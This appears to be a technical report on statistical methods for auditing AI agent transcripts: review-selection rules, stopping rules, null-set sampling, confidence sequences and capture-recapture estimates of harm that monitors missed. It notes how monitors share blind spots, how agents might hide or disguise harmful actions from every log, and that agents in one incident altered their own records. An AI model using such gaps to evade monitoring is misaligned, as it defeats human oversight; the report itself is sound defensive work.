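Random review gives every unread window the same chance of being read next. Highest-score review picks the window most likely to contain harm. Uncertainty review picks the window whose verdict is hardest to predict because its probability of harm is closest to 50%. Information review picks the window that should reveal most about a chosen question, such as how common harm is.

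Suppose a company has added an instruction to a task template, and the team wants to know whether the instruction causes agents to send out private data. The team thinks this is 50% likely. It has four unread windows and time to read one.

| Window | Chance of harm if the instruction causes leaks | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: upload to an unknown address, before the change | 95% | 95% | 95% |
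| B: ambiguous command, another template | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C: file transfer under the new instruction | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| D: routine edit, another template | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Highest-score review picks A, uncertainty review picks B and information review picks C. Random review is as likely to pick D as any other.

To calculate expected information, statisticians measure uncertainty with entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability q, it is:

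H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 1 bit when q is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. There is a 20% chance that C is harmful, which would settle the question. If C is harmless, the probability that the instruction causes leaks falls to 37.5%, which leaves 0.954 bits of entropy. The expected entropy after reading C is 0.8 × 0.954, or 0.76 bits, so reading C should provide 0.24 bits of information. The other three windows provide none, because their verdicts are equally likely whether or not the instruction causes leaks. A team that mainly wants to catch incidents should still read A.

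### How ACORN directs expert review

Ecologists have tested these rules on wildlife recordings. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACORN, which chooses which machine-scored recordings an expert should check. It combines the scores and the expert's verdicts in an occupancy model that treats each recording as one visit to a site.

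A high score makes it more likely that a recording contains the species but doesn't prove it. ACORN fits two bell curves to the scores, one for recordings that contain the species and one for recordings that don't. The ratio of the curves' heights at a given score shows how strongly that score favours presence. Suppose a species is audible in 10% of recordings at sites where it lives, so the odds that any one of those recordings contains it are 1 to 9. If a recording's score is 18 times as likely when the species is present as when it is absent, the odds become 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. The same score multiplies the odds that the species lives at the site by 0.9 + 0.1 × 18, or 2.7. Once an expert has checked the recording, the expert's verdict replaces the score.

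Scores would be weaker evidence in the running example, because harmful transcripts are rare and only 2.5% of the windows in them are harmful. A single window's score would have to be about 20,000 times as common among harmful windows as among harmless ones to raise the chance that the transcript contains harm from 0.2% to 50%.

ACORN fits the score curves separately from the occupancy model. An earlier method fitted the two together, which let mistakes about where a species lived distort the score curves, and this in turn made the occupancy estimates worse.

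The review proceeds in batches of 5 sound recordings or 25 days of camera-trap pictures. After each batch, ACORN refits the model and calculates which unreviewed items should most reduce uncertainty about which sites the species occupies, how the environment affects occupancy, and what makes the species easier to detect.

Haucke and colleagues simulated this process for 50 bird species and 25 species photographed by camera traps, using recordings that people had already labelled. They compared the results from each partial review with those from an occupancy model fitted to all the labels. The table shows the median number of recordings, out of 1,302, that had to be reviewed per bird species before the results matched closely. All four rules used the same model and scores.

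| Result that had to match | Random | Highest score | Most information about the whole model | ACORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of sites (90% agreement) | 305 | 130 | 65 | 35 |
| Ranking of sites (correlation of 0.9) | 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Effects of the environment on occupancy | 400 | 175 | 105 | 60 |
| Effects of conditions on detection | 165 | 35 | 25 | 45 |

Both the scores and the selection rule contributed. When the model learned only from expert verdicts, without the scores, it took 205 reviews with the same information rule to reach 90% agreement on occupancy.

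### Why reading the highest scores stayed competitive

Averaged over the whole review of the sound data, ACORN's agreement with the full labels was 6.5 percentage points higher than with random review, but only 1.1 points higher than with highest-score review. The scores worked well for finding confirmed detections, which were rare but valuable because one is enough to show that a species lives at a site.

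Highest-score review often picks sites that have already been checked. In the sound data, only 41% of its first 100 picks came from unchecked sites, compared with 58% of ACORN's. This repetition hurts most when the budget is small. With more reviews, the additional confirmed detections make up for it, and highest-score review catches up with ACORN and sometimes overtakes it. Highest-score review also needed fewer reviews than ACORN to establish what affects detection (35 compared with 45).

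These results may not apply to harmful actions, because Haucke and colleagues studied only the most common species in each dataset and left out extremely rare ones, which are hard to model even with complete labels. The rarest bird they included appeared in 20 of 1,302 recordings, or 1.5%, which is about 300 times the share of harmful windows in the running example. ACORN's advantage over highest-score review also tended to be smaller for less common birds and for those concentrated at few sites.

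A team using ACORN reviews the highest-scoring items until an expert confirms a first detection. Harm is so rare here that the team might use much of its review budget this way anyway. The 90% target would also be meaningless, because it requires estimated occupancy to be within 10 percentage points of the full result on average, and a model that gave every transcript a zero chance of harm would be within 0.2 points.

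Experts can save time by checking only the highest-scoring part of each recording, but this sometimes reduces accuracy. Checking one five-second window per recording cut the audio to review about 120-fold. But even after experts had checked every recording this way, agreement was only 0.895, compared with 0.996 for full recordings. For camera traps, where the scores were more accurate, checking only the highest-scoring image made little difference at first.

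### Selective auditing of agent runs

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a simpler kind of selection on AI agents. A lightweight gate examines each action, and a language model audits only the actions that trigger the gate. On 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, auditing every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs, while the tuned gate caught 72.8% with about 71% fewer audits. The gate also halved the false positive rate from 11.8% to 5.9%, though that was a drop from only eight safe runs to four.

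Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the gated version missed. If the rates held in the running example, gating would reduce the average number of harmful transcripts caught from 16.3 to 14.6 and false alarms from about 1,180 to 590.

When several agents work together, how far an error can spread also matters. *BRA-Audit* (2026) chooses audit points before a run starts, favouring agents whose output reaches many others and agents that have gone many rounds without an audit. This suits a team trying to stop bad output before other agents build on it. But because the schedule is fixed, the findings from one audit can't change what is audited next.

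### When another review is worth its cost

A team can stop when the next review is worth less than it costs. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies this idea to searches that inform a decision, such as whether an earlier invention makes a patent application invalid. One relevant document is enough to decide, so the examiner doesn't need to find the rest.

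Suppose a company plans to keep an agent running but thinks there is a 10% chance that it leaks data. If it does, keeping it running would cost $1 million more than switching it off. Finding out for certain whether the agent leaks would therefore be worth $100,000 on average, which economists call the expected value of perfect information. If the agent does leak, the next window has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it, so reading that window is worth $100 on average. Each review costs $10, so the team should keep reading.

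Fletcher and Stevenson's formula would give the same window a value of only $10. It multiplies the $100,000 by the overall chance of a find, 1 in 10,000, even though the $100,000 already reflects the 10% chance of a leak. Counting the chance of a leak twice makes little difference when harm is likely, but it stops the reading much too early when harm is unlikely.

In their tests, half of the patent applications had a relevant earlier document. With a high bar for abandoning an application, the rule required reading 3.4 documents on average and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A method designed to find a guaranteed share of the relevant documents required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision. For an oversight team, the extra accuracy could easily be worth the extra reading, because missing a harmful action may have serious consequences.

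Each review that finds nothing also lowers the probability that harm exists. How far it falls depends on the chance that the review would have revealed the harm. Starting from 50%, ten empty reviews reduce the probability to 2.7% if each had a 30% chance of revealing the harm, but only to 49.8% if each had a 0.1% chance. The result is accurate only if these chances are, and Fletcher and Stevenson estimate them from past cases. If the agent leaks data in a way that the risk score doesn't recognise, the windows at the top of the list may have almost no chance of revealing it, yet the calculated probability would still fall with each empty review.

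### When conclusions stop changing

A different approach is to stop when further reading no longer affects the answer. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested this on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, such as whether a test detects more than 75% of cases of a disease. Its more reliable rule stops when the 95% confidence interval is entirely above or below the threshold. For questions about detection rates, this rule left 74% of documents unread and found only 42% of the relevant studies, but its conclusion matched the one from the full evidence 93% of the time.

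An oversight team could use this rule to test whether harm affects more than 1 in 1,000 transcripts. However, Fletcher and Stevenson warn that estimates based on few data points are unstable, so the rule may stop a review too early or too late. Reviews for rare harm often find no harmful actions.

Haucke and colleagues compared three stopping signals for ACORN. The first, convergence of the model-fitting software, was a poor guide to whether more labels would change the results. Two other rules worked better: stopping when no unread recording is expected to add much information, and stopping when successive batches hardly change the model's conclusions. Neither rule has a universal threshold, because the right one depends on how much effort review takes and how stable the conclusions need to be.

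Both of these signals come from the model, so they can't reveal harm that the model has no basis to predict. If the first few batches in the running example contained no harm, the estimated rate might barely change, and a rule that stops the review once its conclusions are stable could end it almost immediately.

### A run of empty reviews

When reviewers read windows in order of risk score, they can't use the rule of three on a long run without finds to decide when to stop, because the windows in that run aren't a random sample of the unread material. For example, suppose they choose in advance a block of 5,000 windows near the end of their reading and find nothing in it. The rule's upper bound of 3 in 5,000 would not apply to the windows they haven't read.

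The bound would still hold if harm were no more common at lower scores, because the unread windows would then contain harm no more often than the 5,000. That assumption may be reasonable for a familiar attack, but not for harm that the scores don't detect.

Legal teams face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case, a process called technology-assisted review. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of stopping rule. Heuristic rules rely on patterns, such as relevant documents turning up less often, while certification rules use a random sample to provide a statistical guarantee.

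One of their certification rules stops the review once it has found a set number of relevant documents from a random sample. Before the main review, the team labels random documents until it has, for example, 14 relevant ones. The main review can proceed in any order, and it stops when it has come across all 14. The team can then be 95% confident that the review has found at least 80% of all relevant documents. If it had found less than 80%, the chance of its having come across all 14 would be below 0.8^14, or 4.4%. Finding 28 of a set of 30 gives the same guarantee, and larger sets usually reduce the risk of reading far more than necessary.

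Finding relevant documents by random sampling takes many reviews when they are rare. In one of Lewis and colleagues' test categories, only 0.24% of documents were relevant, so each relevant one came with about 410 irrelevant ones. In the running example, finding one harmful window at random would take about 20,000 reviews, so finding 14 would take 280,000, or 14 times the budget. Using planted cases would take far fewer reviews, but the guarantee would then apply only to harm that is as easy to find as the planted cases.

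### Checking what nobody read

A safeguard that takes less work is to finish by reading a random sample of the unread material. Lawyers call the documents that a search leaves out the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug company should check its null set after a keyword search. The company objected to the expense, but the court found a random sample reasonable and proportionate because it would help show how much the search had missed.

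The plaintiffs had proposed a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which is about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that the exact figure, 2,399, became so familiar in legal work that it turned into a stopping rule, which ends a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. A sample of this size is far too small for rare harm. In the running example, even if 2,400 windows sampled from the unread 99% were all clean, the unread windows could still include about 2,500 harmful ones.

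Gilbert (2018) ordered a more thorough check in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. If software has excluded some documents from review, an expert judges a mixed set of 500 documents found relevant in the review, 500 that reviewers rejected and 2,000 that nobody read, without knowing which group each came from. An oversight team could copy this blind check, because a reviewer who knows that a window comes from the unread pile may expect it to be harmless and read it less carefully.

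The order then scales up the results to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found. This works poorly for rare harm. Suppose the team in the running example has found the 80 harmful windows in the top-scored 1%, then reads a random 2,000 of the remaining windows. True recall is 80%, but the team has a 98% chance of finding no harmful windows in the sample, which would make its estimate 100%. If it finds one, that window represents 990 harmful windows, and the estimate falls to 7.5%.

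Under Gilbert's order, the decision to stop depends on both recall and whether the missed documents are important and new. The review continues if a substantial number are. An oversight team has even more reason to look at what it found, because a single unfamiliar kind of attack in the final sample would justify more reading, whatever the estimated recall.

### Looking at the data more than once

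If the team finds harm in the final sample, it will probably read more, improve its risk scores and test again. Lewis and colleagues warn that repeating this until a sample contains no harm invalidates the guarantee, much as enlarging a failed audit sample does. Suppose the unread material contains enough harm that each sample has only a 5% chance of containing none, and the extra reading hardly reduces the amount of harm left. Over five attempts, the chance of getting at least one sample without harm rises to 23%.

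A team that plans up to five tests can allow a 1% chance of error in each. The bound from a clean sample then rises from 3/n to about 4.6/n, so each sample has to be about 50% larger to give the same bound.

A team that wants to check its results after every review needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with say 95% probability, all contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that an ordinary confidence interval guarantees its stated probability only if the team fixes the sample size or stopping time before seeing any data. A confidence sequence stays valid however often the team checks and whenever it stops.

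*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method for yes-or-no verdicts on a finite collection. The team starts with a provisional probability for each possible number of harmful windows and updates these probabilities after every random review. At any point, the team can rule out any number whose probability has fallen to a twentieth or less of its starting value. The chance of ever ruling out the true number is at most 5%.

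This holds for any starting probabilities the team chooses before seeing the data, but a poor choice widens the interval. After 20,000 clean windows in the running example, an ordinary bound allows about 300 harmful windows. If the team starts by treating every possible number as equally likely, the confidence sequence allows about 1,280. If it starts with probabilities that favour small numbers, with an average of 100, the confidence sequence allows about 370. So if the team already expects harm to be rare, being able to stop at any time may widen the interval only a little.

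Confidence sequences also work when the team samples risky windows more often. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating how much of a company's reported money is misstated. The auditor draws transactions one at a time, with a higher chance of drawing those that are larger or that an AI system scores as more suspicious. The method corrects for these unequal chances. The auditor stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough, which can happen much sooner if the suspicion scores are accurate. The interval remains valid even if the scores are useless, and one version of the method learns to stop using them.

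An oversight team could use this approach with its own risk scores if every unread window still has a reasonable chance of being drawn. Otherwise, the interval stays wide until the team has drawn many windows. If half of 20,000 draws were uniformly random and no harm was found in any of the windows drawn, the upper bound would be about 600 harmful windows at best, twice the bound from 20,000 uniform draws.

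## How many harmful actions did every check miss?

When harm is rare, a random sample of unread material will usually contain none of the harmful actions that a search missed. Capture-recapture instead uses the overlap between two separate searches to estimate how many were missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers adapted the method to estimate how many defects an inspection had missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch. An oversight team could do the same with two detectors, meaning any monitors, reviewers or other checks that cover the same activity.

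### Estimating from the overlap

Suppose detector A finds 30 harmful actions and detector B finds 24, and people confirm them all. Eighteen are on both lists.

| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 18 | 12 |
| A misses it | 6 | Unknown |

B found 18 of A's 30 actions, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all harmful actions, its 24 finds are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

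N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of actions on both. Together the detectors found 36 different actions, so they missed about four.

The formula tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it fails when there is none. Chapman's correction reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 31 × 25 / 19 − 1 ≈ 39.8

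The usual 95% interval extends to about 45, so the detectors may have missed anywhere from none to nine.

Chapman's formula gives a number even when that number isn't useful. In the running example, two separate uniform checks of 20,000 windows would each find about one of the 20 episodes, with less than a 5% chance of finding the same one. If each finds one and they differ, Chapman's estimate is three episodes, far below the true 20. For harm this rare, the method needs detectors that cover nearly everything and each find a good share of the harm.

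The Lincoln-Petersen estimate also needs accurate lists. If A's list included six false alarms that B didn't share, the estimate would rise from 40 to 48. It would also rise to 48 if the team didn't notice that three pairs of reports described the same action, which would cut the overlap from 18 to 15. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) describes this kind of matching error as a potential source of bias in official statistics. Wildlife surveys that identify animals from genetic samples have a similar problem, because a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again.

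### When detectors share blind spots

The estimate of 40 assumes that B is as likely to find the actions A missed as the ones A found. If there were 20 more harmful actions that neither detector could find, the lists and the estimate would be the same, but the true total would be 60.

Detectors don't have to be completely blind to the same actions for this to matter. Suppose there are 100 harmful actions, half obvious and half subtle, and each detector independently catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50 on average, and 41 are on both lists:

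50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61

The detectors have found 59 different actions, so the estimate suggests that they missed two. They actually missed 41.

Something similar happens with real AI reviewers. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 265 code changes, each with a known security flaw. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. Together they found 206 and missed 59, but Lincoln-Petersen would put the total at about 208, implying that they missed only two. All eight models in the study missed the same 23 flaws. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been less than one. These flaws were programmers' mistakes rather than harmful actions by agents, and Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the shared misses came from difficult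 cases, strict or mistaken grading, or similar training. Any of these would make the estimate too low.

Using detectors from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors by AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as errors by judges from the same provider. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

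A team can also create dependence through its own procedures. Suppose it shows B's reviewers six of the 12 actions that only A found, and they confirm all six. B's list grows to 30 and the overlap to 24, so the estimate falls to 37.5, even though B found nothing new. The two lists should therefore be complete before anyone compares them. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If A specialises in data theft and B in sabotage, for example, their lists will overlap too little.

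### What a third detector can and can't settle

With three detectors, a team can see some of the dependence between them. Suppose a third detector, C, finds 21 harmful actions, including three that the first two missed.

| Found by | Actions |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 |
| A and B only | 6 |
| A and C only | 4 |
| B and C only | 2 |
| A only | 8 |
| B only | 4 |
| C only | 3 |
| None | Unknown |

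Of the 21 actions that C found, B found 12 of the 16 that A also found but only two of the five that A missed. The odds that B found an action were therefore 12 to 4 if A had found it and 2 to 3 if A had missed it, which gives an odds ratio of 4.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that A and B were independent.

A log-linear model writes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. There is a baseline, a term for each detector, and a term for each pair that tends to find the same actions. These seven terms use up all seven known counts. To estimate the eighth, the model has to assume that there is no three-way interaction, which here means that the odds ratio between A and B is also 4.5 among the actions C missed. The number that all three missed is then:

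(12 × 8 × 4 × 3) / (6 × 4 × 2) = 24

The three detectors found 39 different actions and missed an estimated 24, for a total of 63, compared with an estimate of 40 from A and B alone. The total of 63 assumes an odds ratio of 4.5 among the actions C missed. If that ratio were 1, the total would be about 44, and if it were 9, the total would be 87. All three ratios fit the seven known counts perfectly. Even if 4.5 is right, the counts are so small that the 95% interval for the number missed is roughly 2 to 300.

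More detectors don't remove the need for such an assumption. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) reanalysed four lists that together recorded 4,400 civilians killed in the 1999 Kosovo war. Assuming no four-way interaction among the lists gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths, while assuming that two of the lists were independent gave 9,691. They prefer the second assumption because the organisations behind those two lists interviewed refugees in similar areas and made no effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses. They advise against publishing an estimate if nobody can justify any assumption for the dataset. The usual assumption, that the highest-order interaction is zero, is doubtful when one source refers cases directly to another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues,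 2014) shows that this interaction is then often not zero, which can seriously bias the estimate.

A more cautious option is to report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) calculates intervals from a stated limit on the dependence between lists. In the two-detector example, the number missed is four times the odds ratio between A and B, so a team confident that the ratio was between 1 and 3 could report 4 to 12 missed actions, before allowing for chance. The limit is hard to choose. For the two GPT models that reviewed code, the true odds ratio was about 37.

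Planted cases could help, because the team knows how many of them both detectors missed. Suppose that out of 100 planted cases, both detectors find 52, only A finds 23, only B finds 8 and neither finds 17. The odds ratio is (52 × 17)/(23 × 8), or 4.8, which would raise the estimate of missed real actions from four to about 19. The dependence between the detectors has to be the same for planted cases as for real ones, but the planted cases don't have to be as hard to find.

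### Counting actions that no log recorded

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies capture-recapture to gaps in the logs themselves. It uses logs in place of detectors to estimate the total number of actions, harmful or not, that changed the agent's environment or sent data out. The study considers systems where each log loses some records and no trusted counter numbers every action, since the last number on such a counter would give the total.

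The main experiment used a live test system in which two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents. Each run lasted about two minutes and included 316 to 353 actions. There were three sources of evidence:

- activity records that the programs sent out through a relay
- access logs from the receiving side, sent through a second relay
- the end state, meaning the final contents of the environment and any outgoing messages

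The end state doesn't show actions that a later action undid or overwrote. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions, but the estimator didn't have access to it.

In the main condition, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The software lost records without any simulated deletions. On average, 6.8% of actions, or about 23 per run, were missing from all three sources.

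The estimator treated the two relayed logs as one list and the end state as the other, then applied Lincoln-Petersen. It widened its 95% confidence interval when the pattern of recorded actions varied a lot between sessions. Coverage was the share of runs in which this interval contained the true count. Before the runs, Theodoro registered a criterion for success with two parts: the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for coverage had to be at least 90%, and fewer than 5% of the estimator's intervals could lack an upper limit.

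Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 under integrity rules fixed in advance, mostly because the laptop running the test had slept or slowed down. The intervals contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, or 97%. The lower confidence bound on coverage was 94.4%, and every interval had an upper limit, so the study met its criterion. If the excluded runs count as failures, the result is 269 of 300 and the lower bound falls to 85.7%, too low to show that coverage met the 90% target. Twenty of the excluded runs had left complete records, and the estimator succeeded in 19 of them. Counting those 19 as successes gives 288 of 300, but Theodoro made this calculation only after seeing the results.

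The estimate was typically off by about four actions. In 223 of the 277 runs, it was closer to the true count than an estimate based on gaps in the request numbers, though that method didn't use the end state. The wider interval contained the true count noticeably more often than an ordinary Chapman interval based on the same two lists, which contained it in only 250 runs.

Without the end state, using just the two relayed logs, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. The relays had failed together, so the logs had lost many of the same actions, just as two monitors with a shared blind spot miss the same actions.

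These results come from one test system, where nobody tried to tamper with the logs. The runs also reused many of the same sessions, so the 277 runs provide less evidence than 277 independent ones would. Theodoro couldn't estimate this effect precisely enough to be sure the lower end would stay above 90%.

### Failures that the estimate doesn't reveal

Four earlier studies by Theodoro took complete logs from live agents and then deleted records from them. They used a three-log model that allowed dependence between pairs of logs. The table shows how often the model's 95% interval contained the true count.

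| Problem | Coverage | Coverage without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| The same, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A tool whose individual actions no log lists | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| A fifth more loss for actions the end state can't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Matching actions by effect can pair two different actions that did the same thing, which creates false overlap. The agent took 86% of its actions through the tool in the third row, which ran a script of many actions while the logs recorded only the call that started it. The intervals became several times wider, but a team with nothing to compare them with would have had no reason to suspect that the agent was acting in a way the logs did not show.

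Theodoro did not preregister the analyses behind the last two results. When loss was a fifth higher for actions the end state couldn't show, the intervals were barely wider than usual, so nothing suggested that most of them were wrong. Loss in blocks is easier to fix. When that test was repeated with the wider interval, coverage returned to 95.2%, though the interval was two and a half to three times as wide.

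False records are even worse. When 5% of the lines in all three logs were forged, the interval never contained the true count. This matters because agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some of their own records.

From these results, Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the estimate:

1. No trusted counter of all actions is available. If there is one, the team should read it instead.
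2. The team can match records of the same action exactly, preferably with an ID that the model can't alter.
3. For every route an action can take, at least two logs list each action separately, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One source is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that source as all other actions.
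6. The confidence interval allows for losses in blocks.

A team has to check these conditions by examining how its system works, because the estimate looks much the same whether or not they hold. The main experiment met all of them but didn't test each one separately. The fifth is probably the hardest to establish, since it concerns actions missing from the other logs.

### From missing records to unrecognised harm

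Theodoro's method could help a team measure gaps in its sampling frame, but it doesn't show how many of the missing actions were harmful. If an agent hides its harmful actions, they may be much more common among the missing actions than among those in the frame. If it hides them from every source, they violate the fifth condition, and the method's estimate will be too low.

Harm can also be recorded in the logs without anyone recognising it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that scored logged conversations on three dimensions. Of 30 confirmed patterns of faulty behaviour, 15 involved matters that none of the dimensions covered, such as safety or keeping track of the task, so the judge could not report them in its scores. A second judge with the same scoring system would have had the same gap.

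To estimate how much harm went unrecognised, a team would need detectors that meet similar conditions. It would have to count harmful episodes, not flagged windows, and at least two detectors would have to be able to catch each kind of harm. One detector should also use different evidence from the rest. For data theft, the team could compare a monitor that reads transcripts with network records of what left the company. Two monitors that read the same transcript are more likely to miss the same episodes, like the two relays that went down together.

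The fifth condition would again be the hardest to meet. Thefts the monitor misses would have to be as likely to show up in the network records as thefts it catches. An agent that disguises a transfer as a routine backup may well evade both. Misses can also cluster. If a monitor overlooks every theft from one task template, for example, the interval would have to treat those cases as a group.

The closest test with AI reviewers is a project by Parit Kansal, cited by Theodoro, that used capture-recapture with AI judges to count labelling errors. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count of the errors the judges found. A team with two similar monitors would therefore do better to report the 36 confirmed actions in the first example as a minimum than to present 40 as the total.

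## Which design does best under a fixed budget?

A team can divide its 20,000 reviews among random windows, high-scoring windows and the neighbours of windows already confirmed as harmful. The best division depends on where the harm is, which the team doesn't know when it sets its budget. But we can calculate how each design would do under different assumptions about where the harm is, and see which designs fail badly when the team assumes wrong.

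### Five designs on four populations

Each population below has the 20 harmful episodes of the running example, and each episode is five windows long. Episodes come from randomly chosen templates unless they were deliberately given the same one.

- Visible: the top-scored 1% of windows contains 16 episodes whole, and the other four lie elsewhere.
- Hidden: all 20 episodes lie outside the top 1%.
- One template: all 20 lie outside the top 1%, in transcripts from the same template of 100.
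- Mixture: eight episodes lie in the top 1%, eight lie outside it in one template, and four lie outside it in unrelated templates.

The team chooses among five designs:

- Top scores only: read the whole top 1%.
- Uniform: read 20,000 random windows.
- Risk-weighted: read a random 15,000 windows in the top 1% and a random 5,000 elsewhere.
- Adaptive: read 16,000 random windows and keep 4,000 reviews in reserve for the template of the first find. If there is no find, continue reading at random until there is one, then switch to its template.
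- Combined: read every fifth window of the top 1% (4,000 reviews) and 12,000 random windows elsewhere. Keep 4,000 in reserve, as in the adaptive design, but only for a find outside the top 1%.

The combined design follows up only on episodes found outside the top 1%, because these suggest harm that the scores miss. Each cell of the table gives the chance of finding at least one episode, then the average number found. The calculations assume that reviewers recognise all the harm they read and raise no false alarms.

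| Design | Visible | Hidden | One template | Mixture | Upper bound on harmful windows if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores only | 1.00; 16 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1.00; 8 | None |
| Uniform | 0.63; 1.0 | 0.63; 1.0 | 0.63; 1.0 | 0.63; 1.0 | 300 |
| Risk-weighted | 1.00; 16 | 0.22; 0.3 | 0.22; 0.3 | 1.00; 8.1 | 1,190 outside the top 1% |
| Adaptive | 0.63; 1.0 | 0.63; 1.0 | 0.63; 12 | 0.63; 2.6 | 300 |
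| Combined | 1.00; 16 | 0.56; 0.8 | 0.56; 10 | 1.00; 10 | 370 outside the top 1% |

Reading only what scores highest works as well as any other design when the scores are good, but finds nothing when they aren't. The adaptive design never does worse than the uniform check and does far better when the harmful actions share a template, but it doesn't make use of good scores.

The combined design finds the most in the mixture and comes close to the best result in two other columns. It does worst on hidden, unrelated harm, where its chance of finding at least one episode is 0.56, compared with 0.63 for the uniform check, because 4,000 reviews go to a part of the collection with no harm. That loss is fairly small next to the possible gain. If the top 1% contained just one of the 20 episodes, the combined design would find about 1.8 on average, compared with 1.0 for the uniform check.

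The mixture column makes the designs that use scores look better than they are, since most of their finds are episodes the scores had already picked out. The chance of finding at least one of the 12 hidden episodes is 45% with the uniform check, 39% with the combined design and only 14% with the risk-weighted one. These figures are the most relevant for a team that mainly fears an unfamiliar kind of harm.

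Every design except the first can also give an unbiased estimate of the total number of harmful windows, provided the team leaves out whatever it finds with the reserve. With visible harm, the standard error is about 57 windows for the combined design, 89 for the risk-weighted one and 100 for the uniform check. With hidden harm, it is 100 for the uniform check, 128 for the combined design and 199 for the risk-weighted one. None of these estimates is precise, since the true total is 100 windows in both cases.

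### When reviewers miss some of what they read

The combined design reads only one window of each episode in the top 1%, which leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose reviewers recognise a harmful window with probability 0.7, and their misses are independent. In the visible population, the average number of episodes found changes as follows:

| Design | Reviewers recognise everything | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
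| Risk-weighted | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Combined | 16.2 | 11.3 |

Under the risk-weighted design, reviewers read three-quarters of the top windows, so they usually get several chances to catch each episode. That repetition looked wasteful when reviewers made no mistakes. The team can recover most of the combined design's loss by moving 4,000 reviews from the random part to the top 1% and reading two in every five windows there. It would then find about 14.6 episodes, but the bound outside the top 1% would rise from 370 to about 500. If reviewers miss every window of an episode for the same reason, reading more of its windows doesn't help under either design.

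### What the designs cost

Under any of the designs, carefully reviewing 20,000 windows means reading 50 million tokens, which takes about 1,670 hours if people do it. The designs differ in what the team learns from the review and in how much work it takes to produce risk scores.

| Design | Tokens read to produce scores | Tokens reviewed carefully | Hours of reading per episode found (mixture) |
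|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 50 million | 1,700 |
| Adaptive | 0 | 50 million | 640 |
| Risk-weighted | 5 billion | 50 million | 205 |
| Combined | 5 billion | 50 million | 165 |

A separate scoring model has to read the whole collection, which is 100 times as much text as the careful review covers. Even if it costs a hundredth as much per token, scoring doubles the computing bill. A fair comparison would give the uniform check the same budget, enough for 40,000 random windows. Its chance of finding at least one episode then rises to 0.87, and it finds 1.9 episodes on average, still far below the 16 found with good scores. Scoring costs much less if the agent's own model produces the scores right after its work, as in Anthropic's self-assessment method.

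People can also leave the first reading to a strong model and check only what it flags. If the model wrongly flags one harmless window in 1,000, they have about 20 false alarms to check. This takes 30 hours at 90 minutes each, the time human auditors had for each record in the sabotage study. If the model wrongly flags one in 100, the checking takes 300 hours. The designs that favour high scores will probably produce more false alarms than this, because the strong model is more likely to flag harmless windows with high scores.

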